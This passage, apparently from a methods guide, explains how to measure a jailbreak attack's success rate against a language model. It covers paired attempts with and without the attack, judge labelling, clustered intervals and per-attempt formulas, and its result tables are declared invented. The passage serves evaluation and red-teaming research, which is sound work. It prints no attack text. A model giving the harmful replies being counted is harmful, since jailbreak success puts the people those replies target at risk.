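Suppose a tester wants to know how much more often a model answers 200 harmful requests when an attack is used. The tester keeps all 200, including any that the model answers without the attack, and sends each one ten times with the attack and ten times without it. Both conditions use the same model version, temperature, system instructions and maximum reply length, and every run has a new seed. The attack uses one fixed prompt per request, which the tester prepared without querying this model, because such queries would also count as attempts.

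One judge labels all 4,000 replies once, in shuffled order, at temperature 0 and with instructions that the tester fixed in advance. The report names the judge's version and includes the instructions. These are invented results:

| Requests | Harmful replies in 10 attempts with the attack | Harmful replies in 10 plain attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
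| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The tester reports all three success rates for both conditions:

| | Attack | Plain request | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 19% | 7% | 12 points | 9.2 to 14.8 |
| At least once in ten | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 14.4 to 25.6 |
| Every time in ten | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.0 to 8.0 |

The tester clusters the intervals by request, as in the earlier calculation for objections. For success per attempt, the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 20.4 points, so the standard error is 20.4/√200, or 1.45 points.

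A tester who first sent each plain request once and kept only those the model refused would have about 186 requests left. The attack would succeed at least once on about 66 of them, or 35 percent. About 26 of the 186 would produce a harmful reply if the plain request were sent up to nine more times, but a reader would probably compare the attack's 35 percent with zero.

The same data give the rates for fewer attempts. For a request with s successes in ten runs, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is the share of all possible sets of K runs that contain a success:

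1 − C(10 − s, K) / C(10, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K runs from n. With five attempts, the attack succeeds at least once on 36 percent of requests and the plain request on 14 percent. Publishing the number of successes for each request lets readers do this calculation for whatever number of attempts another study used.

The tester should also have people check the replies that affect the result most. Of the 40 requests that drew at least one harmful reply with the plain wording, 20 drew only one, so a single mistake by the judge could have caused each of those 20 to be counted. If people judged eight of those 20 replies harmless, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts would fall from 20 to 16 percent, while the success rate per attempt would fall only from 7.0 to 6.6 percent.
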